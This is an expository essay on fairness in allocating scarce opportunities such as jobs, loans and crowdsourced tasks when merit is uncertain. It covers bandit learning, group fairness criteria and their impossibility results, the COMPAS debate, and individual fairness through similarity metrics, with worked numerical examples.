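# Fairness in allocating scarce opportunities under uncertainty: individual, group and merit-based criteria

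## Allocating scarce opportunities when merit is unknown

Fair allocation is the problem of deciding who should receive an opportunity when more people want it than can have it. Crowdsourcing platforms hand out paid tasks, employers pick applicants to interview, banks pick borrowers, and algorithms now make or shape many of these choices. The decision maker, which can be a person, firm or algorithm, gains something from each allocation, such as a finished task or a repaid loan. Economists call this gain utility. Merit is the quality that should justify choosing one candidate over another, such as job performance, ability to repay or, in disaster relief, need.

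Scarce opportunities would be much easier to allocate fairly if everyone could see each candidate's merit. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (Singh, Kempe and Joachims, 2021) starts from the largely uncontroversial rule that a candidate with no more merit than another should not get more of the resource. If merit is visible, ranking candidates from best to worst satisfies this rule and maximizes the decision maker's utility, though some candidates still get nothing.

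Decision makers see only evidence of merit. Singh and colleagues imagine two job applicants with grade averages of 3.9 and 3.8. The gap is weak evidence that the first applicant is better. Suppose the second still has a 45 percent chance of being better. An employer who always picks the higher grade average gives the second applicant no chance of the job, and will often turn away the better person. A mistaken ranking harms candidates only because there are too few places for everyone.

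For example, a crowdsourcing platform might have 1,000 tasks to assign, one at a time, among four workers in two groups. Each worker's chance of completing a task successfully stays the same, even with practice.

| Worker | Group | True success rate | Expected successes, all tasks to A1 | Expected successes, 250 tasks each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A | 0.9 | 900 | 225 |
| A2 | A | 0.6 | 0 | 150 |
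| B1 | B | 0.5 | 0 | 125 |
| B2 | B | 0.3 | 0 | 75 |
| Total | | | 900 | 575 |

Giving all the work to A1 maximizes the platform's successes but leaves three workers with none. Dividing the work equally produces 325 fewer successes. The platform does not know the success rates at the start, so it cannot make an informed choice between these two extremes.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The simplest cause is a small sample. Suppose the platform tries A2 and B1 on ten tasks each, and A2 is the better worker. B1 will still finish with more successes about 25 percent of the time, and they will tie another 16 percent. This kind of error becomes less likely as the sample grows, but even with 100 tasks each, B1 comes out ahead about 7 percent of the time.

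More of the same data will not correct a biased measure. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a released prisoner will commit another crime. The available records show arrests rather than crimes, and police arrest more people in the neighbourhoods they patrol more heavily. Their other example is the SAT, an American college entrance test. If students from a majority group hire tutors, sit the test several times and report only their best score, while minority students do none of this, the same score means something different for each group. A formula that minimises the average error will mostly fit the majority, because there are more of them.

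Recruitment data has the same weakness. Clicks, interviews and offers measure different things, as the review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, and none of them measures suitability for the job. They also depend on where an applicant's name appeared in a list and on recruiters' earlier decisions. An applicant whom no recruiter saw has no clicks, so a system that treats a lack of clicks as a rejection counts missing evidence against that applicant.

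Merit can also be unknown because it does not exist yet. An applicant's performance over the next five years depends partly on events that have not happened. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* by interviewing 40 families from a long-running American survey. Hundreds of researchers had earlier tried to predict the children's school grades at 15 from data collected up to age 9. The best attempt had an R² of 0.19, where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. One boy, Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and reported 1.75. Data collected by age 9 could not have recorded what happened that term, when he attended online school from the basement and often played video games there. His grades recovered after his mother put a stop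 to this.

Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) ran a much wider test on the same survey in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, training up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. Most outcomes were not very predictable, although some were much more so than others. Even for the most predictable outcomes, the elaborate procedure typically predicted little better than a very simple one.

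These prediction studies do not show that lives are unpredictable in principle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that larger datasets and more informative measurements might improve predictions, and *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) adds that any claim about predictability holds only relative to some set of information. Both points seem right, but they help a candidate little today, since an employer has to decide with the information it has now. The more practical caveat is that the prediction studies used survey answers to predict children's lives six years ahead. A bank with detailed account records and a two-year loan may well predict better, so the results do not carry over directly to lending or hiring.

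Finally, the decision maker often sees results only for the candidates it chose. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that a policy can look fair among the people it accepted while being unfair to the population as a whole. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants also systematically misrepresent how those algorithms perform on everyone who applies. Because the decision maker's own choices cause these gaps in its data, it can reduce them by choosing differently.

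### Choosing once and choosing repeatedly

How much room there is to choose differently depends on whether the choice recurs. Take two candidates with identical evidence and one position. A coin flip is fair ex ante, meaning before the flip, since both have the same chance. It is not fair ex post: one has the job and the other, equally good as far as anyone can tell, has nothing. If the same two compete a hundred times, with a new flip each time, each wins about half, and the results are roughly fair as well. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why randomising feels more natural for product listings than for a single job. (Some researchers defend lotteries even for one-off choices; *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) objects that a fixed ranking overstates how certain the predictions are.)

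Repetition also lets the decision maker learn. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models university admissions both as a single selection and as a yearly one in which the grades of last year's students inform the next decision. But the candidates are different people each year, so an applicant rejected in the first year doesn't benefit from what the university learns later, whereas a worker on a crowdsourcing platform may return the next day and benefit from what the platform has learned.

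Learning more about candidates sometimes requires choosing one who does not currently look best. This is called exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which is choosing the candidate who does. In *Hiring as Exploration* (2025), Li, Raymond and Bergman argue that standard hiring algorithms only exploit, and so may keep favouring groups with a proven record. They also observe that the usual worry about trading quality for diversity assumes that firms can predict quality perfectly. If firms cannot, departing from the predicted ranking need not lower the quality of the people they hire.

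The incentive to explore can still be very weak. Singh and colleagues describe a job portal that must recommend one person. It knows of a majority candidate with merit 1, and it knows that one of 50 minority candidates has merit 1.01 and the rest have 0, but not which one. If the portal recommends the majority candidate, it loses only 0.01 in utility, while the minority candidates bear almost all of the harm from the uncertainty because none of them is recommended. Suppose instead that the portal must give each person a chance equal to their probability of being the best. Each minority candidate then has a 1 in 50 chance, and the portal's expected utility drops to about 0.02. This rule raises the portal's gain from identifying the best candidate from 0.01 to 0.99. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that whether fairness rules always strengthen the incentive to gather information is an open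 question.

### The bandit problem

Mathematicians study repeated choice with learning as the multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several arms with unknown payout rates and can learn about an arm only by pulling it. In each round, an algorithm picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. On the crowdsourcing platform, the arms are the workers, a round is a task, and the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

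The standard measure of performance is regret, the utility lost compared with a policy that knew every merit from the start. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines it as follows:

regret after T rounds = T × (true rate of the best arm) − (sum of the true rates of the arms chosen)

Equal shares on the platform have a regret of 900 − 575 = 325. A good learning algorithm has some regret early on while it explores, but its regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret measures only the decision maker's losses, so a policy that gave every task to A1 from the start would have a regret of zero.

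Pure exploitation can fail even by this standard. Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, simulated three arms with true success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A greedy algorithm always picks the arm with the highest current estimate. If the worst arm succeeds in its first two trials, the algorithm keeps picking it, because its estimate settles near 0.7 while the untried arms stay at their starting estimate of 0.5. The algorithm therefore never tries the two better arms.

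One remedy uses confidence intervals, ranges that very probably contain the true rate. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the interval extends √(2 ln T / n) on either side of the observed average, where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm, so quadrupling the number of trials halves the width. The upper confidence bound rule, which the textbook traces to Lai and Robbins in 1985, always picks the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. An arm can therefore be picked because its observed average is high or because it has been tried only a few times.

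These intervals can be very wide. With 1,000 tasks in total, a worker tried 100 times has an interval of plus or minus 0.37. To separate A1 from A2, whose true rates differ by 0.3, the platform would typically need more than 600 tasks for each, or over 1,200 together. The intervals are this wide because the formula allows an error in only about two cases in a trillion. A conventional 95 percent interval for A2 after 100 tasks would be about plus or minus 0.10. Any fairness rule that relies on such intervals will therefore depend heavily on how sure the decision maker must be before treating two candidates differently.

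Thompson sampling, which dates from a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, handles uncertainty by randomising. It works with the posterior distribution, the decision maker's probabilities for each candidate's merit after seeing the evidence. For each task the platform would:

1. draw one plausible success rate for each worker at random from that worker's posterior distribution;
2. give the task to the worker with the highest draw;
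3. observe the result and update that worker's distribution.

Russo and colleagues illustrate this with three arms. The first has 600 successes in 1,000 trials, the second 400 in 1,000, and the third 2 in 5. A greedy algorithm would pick the first arm, probably forever. Thompson sampling picks each arm with a probability equal to the chance, given the evidence, that it is the best. Here those probabilities are about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It almost never picks the second arm, which is almost certainly worse than the first, but keeps testing the third, which might be better. Although the method was built to serve the decision maker, it can also be read naturally as a fairness rule, because it gives candidates chances that match the evidence for them.

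### Three families of criteria

Neither low regret nor good learning settles what the candidates are owed. Researchers have proposed many answers, which fall broadly into three families.

Group criteria compare averages. They may require that two groups have the same selection rate (the fraction of candidates who receive the opportunity), or that the decision maker makes errors equally often in both. Chouldechova and Roth note that an auditor can check these criteria easily and with few assumptions about the data. But they protect only the average member of a group. If the platform had to give group B half the tasks, it could give all 500 to B1 and none to B2.

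Individual fairness requires that similar candidates have similar chances, whatever their group. Chouldechova and Roth credit the idea to a 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. Unlike group criteria, it provides a guarantee for each person, but someone must first decide what counts as similar for the task, and much of the disagreement about fairness recurs in that decision. A2 and B1, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5, might count as similar for routine work but not for work where failures have serious consequences.

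Merit-based criteria require that chances follow merit itself. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, require that the decision maker never favour a worse candidate over a better one. Someone who knew all the merits could obey this rule without losing performance by always choosing the best candidate. Joseph and colleagues show that obeying it while still learning the merits reduces performance, sometimes by a large amount. The rule allows both giving every task to A1 and giving all workers equal shares, since neither favours a worse worker. A more demanding version, which Pokhriyal, Jain and colleagues (2024) apply within groups in *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits*, requires shares in proportion to merit. Under this version, if merit is the success rate, A1 should get three times as many tasks as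 B2, and both extremes in the table are unfair.

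## Equal treatment of groups: selection rates, error rates and calibration

Group criteria differ in which rate they require to match across groups, and each answers a different complaint.

The definitions are simplest if merit is yes or no, meaning that each candidate would either succeed or fail if selected. The decision maker has only a score for each candidate, intended as that candidate's probability of success.

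### Four definitions

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, means equal selection rates:

P(selected | group A) = P(selected | group B)

Requiring equal selection rates across groups addresses the complaint that people from one group rarely get the opportunity. This criterion does not take merit into account, which is an advantage if the available measures of merit are biased. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to jobs and university admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection (the American four-fifths rule is a looser version), but hard to justify for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend.

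Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that do take merit into account. Equal opportunity covers only the candidates who would succeed:

P(selected | would succeed, group A) = P(selected | would succeed, group B)

This rate is the true positive rate. The criterion answers an applicant who would have repaid a loan and complains that the bank turns down such people more often in one group than in another. Equalised odds keeps this condition and adds the same one for candidates who would fail:

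P(selected | would fail, group A) = P(selected | would fail, group B)

This second rate is the false positive rate. The added condition addresses the complaint that weak candidates from one group are selected more often than weak candidates from another.

Calibration within groups is a condition on the scores. For every score s:

P(would succeed | score s, group A) = P(would succeed | score s, group B) = s

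The complaint about uncalibrated scores is that the same score means different things for different groups. This gives a decision maker a clear incentive to treat two people with equal scores differently, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. For yes-or-no decisions, the closest counterpart to calibration is predictive parity, which requires the fraction of selected candidates who succeed, called the positive predictive value (PPV), to be the same in each group.

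The technical literature also uses the terms independence, separation and sufficiency. These correspond respectively to demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity in the review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026).

The criteria also differ in how easy they are to check. An employer can calculate selection rates and PPV from its own records. True and false positive rates, the criteria most directly relevant to rejected candidates, are the hardest to audit. Calculating them requires knowing how those candidates would have done, which an employer usually can't observe because of selective labels.

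### Filling a fixed number of places

Suppose a firm has 70 places and 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups, and its scores are calibrated. In group A, 60 applicants score 0.8, 20 score 0.4 and 20 score 0.2. In group B, 10 score 0.8, 20 score 0.4 and 70 score 0.2. On average, 60 applicants in A and 30 in B would succeed, so the groups' base rates are 0.6 and 0.3.

| Rule | Places (A / B) | Expected successes | True positive rate (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | PPV (A / B) |
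|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 60 / 10 | 56 | 80% / 27% | 30% / 3% | 80% / 80% |
| Demographic parity | 35 / 35 | 45 | 47% / 57% | 18% / 26% | 80% / 49% |
| Equalised odds | 40 / 30 | 48 | 53% / 53% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 53% |

With one cut-off, the firm takes everyone who scores 0.8. This produces the most successes, and only 10 of the 70 places go to B.

To achieve demographic parity, the firm sets a quota of 35 places for each group and fills each quota from the highest score down. In A, it has to draw lots among the 60 applicants who score 0.8, while in B it has to accept five people who score 0.2. This reduces the expected number of successes by 11.

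Equalised odds results in a loss of 8. The split in the last row is also the best one for equal opportunity alone, but only because of these particular numbers. A split that equalises the true positive rates usually leaves the false positive rates unequal.

Setting a quota for each group amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group, with ties broken by lottery. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, report that under fairly mild assumptions, separate cut-offs equalise either selection rates or false positive rates with the smallest loss of overall benefit.

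Equal opportunity also needs only one cut-off per group. Equalised odds can need more, because if the scores predict success better in one group than in the other, there may be no useful pair of cut-offs that equalises both error rates. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a lottery in the group with the better predictions. The decision maker selects everyone above an upper cut-off, nobody below a lower one, and some of those in between at random. This discards information about that group, so the quality of all selections depends on the group with the worst predictions. Hardt and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the decision maker then gains by collecting better data on the worst-predicted group.

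Separate cut-offs disadvantage some individuals. In the last row of the table, 20 applicants in A with a score of 0.8 are rejected, while 20 in B with a score of 0.4 get places.

### Why the criteria conflict

The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups.

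Both statements were true. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. She proved that when base rates differ between groups, equal predictive value makes some gap in error rates unavoidable.

The proof is by counting. Let n be the number of candidates in a group, p its base rate and TPR its true positive rate.

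1. The decision maker selects TPR × p × n candidates who succeed.
2. These make up a fraction PPV of everyone selected, so the number selected who fail is TPR × p × n × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. In total, (1 − p) × n members of the group would fail. Dividing by this number gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and the same true positive rate, the only thing left that can differ is p/(1 − p). Unless the base rates are equal, the false positive rates must then differ too. (The exception is a PPV of 1, where nobody selected fails.)

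If two groups have base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and selection in both has a PPV of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.7, their false positive rates are 0.26 and 0.075 respectively. In a group of 400 with the higher base rate, the decision maker selects 168 of the 240 people who would succeed and 42 of the 160 who would fail. In a group of 400 with the lower base rate, the decision maker selects 84 of the 120 who would succeed and 21 of the 280 who would fail.

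Closing this gap means giving up something else. To lower the first group's false positive rate to 0.075 at the same PPV, the decision maker would have to cut that group's true positive rate from 0.7 to 0.2. If it instead keeps the true positive rate at 0.7 and sets the false positive rate at 0.075 in both groups, the PPV is 0.93 in the first group and 0.8 in the second.

This conflict is milder for opportunities than for criminal justice. A false positive from COMPAS could deprive an innocent person of their freedom. In hiring or lending, a false positive is someone who gets a chance and fails, and the candidates with the clearest grievance are those who were turned away but would have succeeded. Chouldechova's identity allows equal opportunity and predictive parity to hold together, and the example above satisfies both. However, weak candidates in the first group still get a chance 3.5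 times as often as weak candidates in the second. That may be tolerable if only people who would succeed have a claim to the opportunity, but it is harder to accept if weak candidates benefit from the chance itself, for example by gaining experience.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They showed that three conditions can all hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score in both groups for people who would succeed, and the same average score in both groups for people who would fail.

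The idea of the proof fits into two equations. Let x be the average score of people who would fail and y the average score of people who would succeed. The second and third conditions make x and y the same in both groups, and calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3:

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.6

0.7x + 0.3y = 0.3

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions, including the useless one in which everybody gets the same score.

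Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Requiring equal average scores, a version of demographic parity, conflicts more directly with calibration when base rates differ, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate.

Calibration and equal error rates conflict because outcomes are uncertain and base rates differ between groups, not because places are scarce. If the firm knew which 90 applicants would succeed, it could hold a lottery among them for the 70 places and satisfy both equalised odds and predictive parity. The lottery would still violate demographic parity, since about 47 places would go to A and 23 to B.

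### Objections to equal rates

A firm can satisfy demographic parity even if it chooses badly within one group. Hardt and colleagues credit this objection to the 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues. In the example, the firm could give all of B's 35 places to people who score 0.2. The selection rates would match, but the firm could expect only seven of those people to succeed. This could also happen to a lesser degree without malice, if a firm had little data on B and chose almost at random. It would then expect 10 or 11 successes instead of the 17 it could have had.

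Equal opportunity discourages careless selection, because the firm would need 53 places instead of 30 to reach 53 percent of B's good applicants by choosing at random. But the firm could still meet the criterion while neglecting part of the group, such as older women. Chouldechova and Roth describe methods from 2018 that enforce a group criterion across a very large number of overlapping subgroups. These methods make such neglect harder, although someone still has to decide which characteristics define the subgroups.

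Corbett-Davies and Goel object to error rates as a measure of fairness. With one cut-off, the firm holds every applicant to the same standard, yet the false positive rates are 30 percent in A and 3 percent in B. B's rate is lower because it averages over everyone in B who would fail, and most of them score 0.2, far below the cut-off. An error rate therefore depends on a group's mix of clear and borderline cases as well as on how the decision maker treats them. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality because the rate reflects people away from the cut-off, which is the margin where the decision is made.

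Corbett-Davies and Goel use the Broward County data to show how equalising false positive rates can do harm. Suppose that detaining a defendant before trial is worthwhile if the risk of a violent offence is at least 25 percent. The best way to equalise false positive rates is then to detain white defendants whose risk is at least 17 percent, but black defendants only if their risk is at least 31 percent. (One sentence in the 2018 text reverses the groups, but the discussion that follows fits only this reading.) The court would then detain some white defendants below the 25 percent threshold and release some black defendants above it. The victims of those released would mostly come from their own communities, so both groups could end up worse off.

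They also reject the idea that a higher false positive rate indicates poorer data. A common measure of predictive quality is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It was 0.76 for black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, even though the false positive rate was much higher for black defendants. A court could equalise the false positive rates by making black defendants' scores less accurate, until this measure fell to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. This weakens the argument that requiring equal error rates encourages better data, but only if the rule covers false positives alone. Equalised odds would prevent this, because a court using such poor scores would also miss more of the people who reoffend.

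The claim that equal rates hurt both groups does not hold when the number of places is fixed. A court can release more people from one group without detaining more from another, but when the firm moves from one cut-off to equalised odds, it takes 20 places from A and gives them to B, so B's applicants gain. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a shortage of resources can justify favouring some groups, and that a bank might set different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth. They also accept that a single cut-off is only as good as the scores behind it, which may rest on biased records such as arrests. Their objection still shows that unequal error rates are weak evidence of a double standard, but it does not determine how many places each group should get.

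Their preferred remedy is to measure individuals better. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supports this with a proof that more accurate classifiers discriminate less by the single-cut-off standard, within a margin and for well-behaved data.

Ordinary people's judgements of fairness also seem to depend on why groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88 percent accurate and one trained only on the second was 78 percent accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three final systems, with accuracies for the two races of 88 and 88, 83 and 83, or 88 and 78 percent. They preferred equal accuracy when the separate models did equally well or when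 they had no information about differences between those models. When the separate models differed in accuracy, they tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer.

The paper is inconsistent about whether unequal amounts of training data made people more or less willing to accept the gap. Most participants came from a university's engineering and computer science mailing lists, its graduate dormitories, and LinkedIn data science groups. Nobody in the scenario was competing for a place, either, so the paper is weak evidence about what rejected job applicants would think.

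Calibration has the opposite weakness of permitting too much. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to black applicants. It scores everyone by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can use them to reject creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. This resembles redlining, an illegal practice in American banking. The firm in the example could go further and give everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.3. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but all 70 places would go to A. The firm's expected successes would also fall, from 56 to 42.

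### Hedden's coins and the replies

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. This challenges the conclusion many researchers drew from the impossibility theorems, that every algorithm must be unfair in some way.

In Hedden's example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and no other method could predict better, so Hedden considers it perfectly fair. Now suppose the coins are distributed between the rooms as follows, and that they land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

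| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

In Hedden's example, selection rates, error rates and predictive values all differ between the groups, even though the base rates are the same. Of the eleven criteria he examines, the example meets only calibration within groups. He concludes that the other ten are not necessary for fairness, though violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

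Critics have disputed both halves of this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports an argument by Hu against giving calibration special status. Scores may be calibrated for men and women, or for black and white people, but unless prediction is perfect, they cannot be calibrated for every group to which a person belongs. If so, what a score means can depend on a person's group.

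Other critics deny that rooms can stand in for race or sex. Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints, in a paper summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023). The encyclopedia describes two more replies of this sort. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonable losses for others. Grant points out that poor people who would repay a loan often have no way to prove it, because they share so many characteristics with people who would not.

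Scarcity makes these replies stronger. Suppose an organiser has 12 prizes for people whose coins land heads, and gives them to the people with the best labels. All 12 go to room A, although just as many coins land heads in room B. If people were assigned to rooms at random, this is bad luck. If room B were instead a group on whom banks had always kept poorer records, the same result would look unjust, even if the labels were accurate and the organiser ignored the rooms.

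Hedden can reply that his argument is about predictions, not the decisions based on them. He suggests that the best response to an unjust outcome may be to keep the algorithm and change how people use its scores, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups. On this view, the firm's scores should be calibrated, and whether to reserve places for B is a separate question about justice. Separating the two questions seems better, but it means that no statistical test of the scores can show that an allocation is fair.

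### Group criteria in learned policies

The discussion so far has taken the scores as given. In practice, an algorithm may learn a policy from past decisions, and this learning can widen the gap between groups. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm sees some facts about a person before it picks an arm, which here is a possible treatment. "Offline" means that it learns from a fixed set of old records and cannot experiment. The people are the recipients, which reverses the roles in the crowdsourcing example.

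The main case is a service that reminds patients to collect prescriptions. It has 320,120 records and 12 possible times to send a reminder, and the reward is 1 if the patient collects the medicine.

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing practice | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Learned, no group constraint | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Learned, with group constraint | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 |

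Without a constraint, both groups gain but women gain more, so the gap grows. Guo and colleagues therefore tell the algorithm to find the policy with the highest average reward for which

|average reward in group A − average reward in group B| ≤ ε

where the user chooses the tolerance ε. The algorithm improves its policy in small steps. Whenever the estimated gap exceeds ε, it gives more weight to rewards in the worse-off group and less to rewards in the better-off one, and it relaxes the weights again once the gap is small enough. The old records show only what happened under the old choices, so the algorithm combines a model's predictions with a correction based on the actual results.

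The constraint often had little effect on the average reward. Guo and colleagues also tested the method on three public datasets converted into bandit problems. In the student performance data, when the records came from random choices, the gap between students with more educated parents and those with less educated parents fell from 0.138 to 0.049, and the average reward stayed at 0.61. When one action dominated the records, the gap fell from 0.158 to 0.035, but the reward dropped from 0.67 to 0.62. The constraint was not always reliable, as the average gap still exceeded the chosen tolerance in 6 of the 15 settings in their main comparison.

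This criterion is most similar to demographic parity, since it compares average benefits regardless of who would have benefited most. It also allows levelling down, because the algorithm can close a gap by making the better-off group worse off. Guo and colleagues warn that the weight on a group can become negative, in which case the algorithm favours choices that harm that group. Limiting the weights would prevent this. In the reminder example the loss to women was only 0.01, but sending one patient a reminder does not prevent another from getting one. When the opportunity is a job or a loan from a limited fund, each extra one that goes to one group because of the constraint is lost by someone in another.

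## Treating similar people similarly, and when this conflicts with group parity

A bank can equalise its approval rates across groups and still accept one applicant while rejecting another who is almost identical. Individual fairness aims to prevent this by requiring similar chances for similar people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011; conference version 2012) turned this idea into a precise rule, and most later work on the subject starts from it.

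"Awareness" means knowing how similar people are to each other, which can include knowing their group. Suppose the most talented students in a minority culture go into engineering, while those in the majority culture go into finance. A firm that recruits from finance courses and ignores cultural background will miss the most talented minority students.

### The rule and the best policy under it

The criterion needs a similarity measure d(x, y), which assigns every pair of people a distance. A distance of 0 means that they are interchangeable for the task, and 1 that they have nothing relevant in common. If M(x) stands for person x's chances of each possible outcome, the rule is

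D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the statistical distance, half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes. When the only outcomes are selection and rejection, D is just the difference between the two people's chances of selection. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, meaning a limit on how fast something can change.

Suppose a bank lends to everyone with a credit score of at least 60 out of 100. Applicant P scores 61 and applicant Q scores 59. A regulator has set the distance between applicants at 0.05 per point of difference in score, up to a maximum of 1, so P and Q are 0.1 apart. The cut-off gives P a chance of 1 of getting a loan and Q a chance of 0. This breaks the rule because their chances differ by 1, which is more than the distance of 0.1 between them.

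The bank's best policy under the rule depends on how much it expects to gain or lose from each loan. Suppose it expects to gain 100 by lending to P and lose 50 by lending to Q, and has no other applicants. It does best by always lending to P and giving Q a 90 percent chance of a loan, for an expected gain of 55. If lending to Q would cost 200, it does best by rejecting Q and giving P a 10 percent chance, for an expected gain of 10. The rule can therefore help the weaker applicant or hurt the stronger one.

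With many applicants, the bank has to use lotteries near the cut-off, because otherwise it would have to accept everyone or reject everyone. If there are applicants at every second point on the scale, neighbours' chances can differ by at most 0.1, so it takes at least ten steps to get from certain rejection to certain acceptance. One policy that obeys the rule raises the chance steadily from 0 at 50 points to 1 at 70, which gives P a 55 percent chance and Q a 45 percent chance.

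To find the best policy, the decision maker solves this problem, where p(x) is x's chance of selection:

maximise the sum of gain(x) × p(x) over all people

subject to 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 for each person, and |p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y) for each pair

The objective and limits are linear, so linear programming, a standard and fairly fast method, can solve the problem exactly. With 200 applicants, this means comparing 19,900 pairs. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance satisfies every limit. A firm with a fixed number of places would also require the chances to sum to that number.

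Treating similar people similarly does not guarantee that better applicants get better chances. Dwork and colleagues point out that one advertiser may want customers with good credit while another wants customers with poor credit, and both can follow the rule using the same similarity measure. Better applicants get better chances only if the decision maker gains by choosing them.

In principle, an applicant can prove a breach of individual fairness by pointing to one other person. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that a failure of any individual criterion should leave finite evidence like this. In practice, a rejected applicant who sees a similar person succeed may have had the same chance and been unlucky. The evidence therefore has to include both people's chances of success, which a bank, for example, would have to disclose.

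### Who decides what is similar

Dwork and colleagues call the similarity measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine a public measure, open to revision, that a regulator would impose or a civil rights organisation would propose. They note that many institutions already use something like it, such as credit scores or a college's formula for combining grades and test results.

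Asking experts to compare every pair of people is impractical for large groups, since 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. Experts could compare a sample of pairs instead, but *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) observes that no method based on samples can guarantee similar treatment for every similar pair, and proposes a weaker guarantee.

People may find it easier to recognise unfair treatment than to measure similarity. *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric* (2018) uses this idea in a bandit problem. In each round, an algorithm assigns chances to several candidates with known characteristics, and an auditor objects if it treats similar candidates too differently. The algorithm assumes that the true measure of similarity is a Mahalanobis distance, which weights differences in characteristics and can account for how they combine. It starts by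 acting as if the true measure were the one that would allow it the most reward, and rules out measures as the auditor objects.

With k candidates per round and m characteristics, the algorithm breaks the rule by more than ε in at most about k²m² log(m/ε) rounds, up to a constant factor, however long it runs. But with four candidates and ten characteristics, k²m² is 1,600, so the guarantee is of little use to a platform with 1,000 tasks. Candidates in the early rounds are also treated unfairly while the algorithm learns what is unfair. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) makes the approach more realistic by keeping the auditor but dropping the assumption about the form of the similarity measure.

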